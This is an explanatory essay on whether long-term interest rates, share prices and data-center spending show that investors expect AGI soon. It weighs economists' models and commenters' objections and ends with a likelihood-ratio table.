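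The same evidence has led to opposite conclusions. When the first version of the paper came out, the economics blog Marginal Revolution answered the title question of its post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) with "No." The 2026 version of the paper concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously, since news about it moves the price of assets that have no direct connection with AI. This later conclusion is more cautious about what investors expect and fits the evidence better. According to Yardeni's *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026), yields also fell during an AI scare in October 2026, despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation.

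These falls can't be the main influence on long-term rates. Thirty lasting falls of 0.1 points would have lowered yields by three points, but real rates rose over the period. Either most of the falls faded after six weeks or something stronger pushed rates up.

### Why AGI might not raise interest rates

Yields could be falling because the gains from AI may be unevenly shared. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, models an economy in which AI enriches shareholders, while the people who set the price of safe bonds gain little or lose wages. Growth in his model rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If he is right, rates can be low even when investors expect AGI soon.

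Chow and colleagues had anticipated this point and gave two replies. The first is that prices reflect investors' views in proportion to their wealth, so the views of the newly rich would dominate. This assumes that the people who gain most from AI also set the price of safe bonds, but in Maresca's model they don't. The second is that an economy can't grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting, which is less persuasive against Maresca's 11%.

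Unequal gains from AI could also push interest rates up. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca assumes that people's share of the gains will depend on how much wealth they own when AI arrives. People therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and lenders demand high rates to part with theirs. In another of Maresca's models, expecting AGI lowers rates instead.

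The effect of growth on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing." If AI creates goods that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that stops aging, people may want to save for them even though they expect to be rich. Chow and colleagues concede that the link between growth and rates could break if growth brings new goods, or if people care only about being richer than their neighbors.

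Neither exception applies to extinction, which should still raise rates. The evidence for that part of the argument comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy, and Americans who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner, but nobody has measured how a market behaves when investors expect everyone to die.

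### Whether anyone would correct the price

Even if the theory is right, bond prices contain information about AGI only if enough investors have thought about it. One commenter on the 2023 post doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind, and called the argument a trap for people who see market prices as slightly mystical. Another said that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, makes bets on interest rates that last for years, and that an employee who wanted to would have to leave and raise at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

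Chow and colleagues reply that the potential profit is too large to ignore. When interest rates rise, a bond fund's price falls by roughly the rise times the fund's duration (its sensitivity to rates). A fund with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% if rates rose by three percentage points. Across the whole US government bond market, they estimate that at least $1 trillion is at stake. A trader would profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, without having to wait 30 years.

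As with contracts on AGI dates, though, the winnings may come too late to be of much use. Borrowing to spend now avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds, but few people can borrow enough to move the market.

Betting against bonds in early 2023 would have made money. A 1.4-percentage-point rise in yields would cut the price of a fund with a 20-year duration by about 28%, before interest and trading costs. But the bet could have paid off because of inflation and government debt, so its success doesn't show that its backers were right about AI.

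The commenters' best test case was the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. US share prices began to crash on February 20, 2020, and one commenter recalled that friends in the community were already stocking up on supplies two weeks earlier. Others replied that most members had not been so sure. Only one participant in a mid-January forecasting tournament had thought the virus was more likely than not to kill 10,000 people. They also noted that the crash began just as the virus was visibly spreading in several countries outside China. On either account, investors reacted within weeks once the evidence was hard to dispute. But if investors need equally plain evidence before they react to AGI, today's prices are weak evidence about whether it will arrive by 2033.

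### Share prices and data centers

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, so high valuations for AI companies do not clearly show that investors expect AGI soon. Chow and colleagues point out that shares would be worthless after extinction, that a government might seize the profits from AGI, and that the company that builds it may not be publicly traded.

Faster growth can even make shares cheaper, because it raises the interest rate that investors use to value future profits. For a share whose dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, a standard formula gives:

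price ÷ annual dividend = 1 / (real rate − growth)

With impatience of 1% and an aversion of 2, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 5% and a price of about 33 times the dividend. Growth of 30% gives a real rate of 61% and a price of about 3 times the dividend. With an aversion of 1, the price is 100 times the dividend at either growth rate. A rise in the stock market could therefore accompany either faster or slower expected growth. In the study of model releases, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia, which makes most AI companies' chips, showed a clear response.

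Spending on data centers supports the community's forecasts more directly. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter in which large technology companies' spending on AI, combined with industry forecasts, implies that expected growth is high and the uncertainty is large. But the executives who approve the spending are insiders, and a data center can pay for itself by selling AI services even if no one builds AGI. The companies' lenders are more independent, but they only need the companies to repay their debts.

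In March 2026, interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth. Halperin discussed why in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### How much weight the bond market deserves

Chow and colleagues interpreted low interest rates to mean either that transformative AI is a long way off or that markets are badly mispriced. They leaned toward the first because investors who bet against markets usually lose. Maresca's work adds a third possibility, that investors expect AGI and the theory about rates is wrong. Economists have long known that they can't test whether a market is efficient without assuming a theory of what its prices should be.

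A likelihood ratio can express the strength of this evidence. Let *q* be the chance that real rates would already be well above 3% if AGI were going to arrive by 2035. Rates would be that high only if investors had seen AGI coming and expected it to cause explosive growth or extinction, and if the theory were right. If AGI is not coming by 2035, rates of about 3% are unsurprising. An outsider who starts with a 50% probability of AGI by 2035 should then update as follows.

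| *q* | Likelihood ratio against AGI by 2035 | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 47% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 9% |

A value of *q* above one half is hard to defend, because economists disagree about whether AGI would raise rates at all, and investors earned their reputation for accuracy by pricing ordinary booms, recessions and wars. No trader has made or lost money by pricing an event like AGI. The bond market is therefore at most a moderate reason to doubt short timelines.

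The level of long-term real interest rates is a stronger reason to doubt that explosive growth will soon follow AGI than to doubt that AGI will arrive soon. An investor could be sure that AGI will arrive in 2033 but expect growth of only 5% a year from then on. That investor would expect growth to average 4.3% over the next 30 years, compared with 2% without AGI. Based on the average effect that Chow and colleagues measured, this increase in expected growth would raise the 30-year real rate by about 1.2 percentage points, slightly less than it has risen since 2022.
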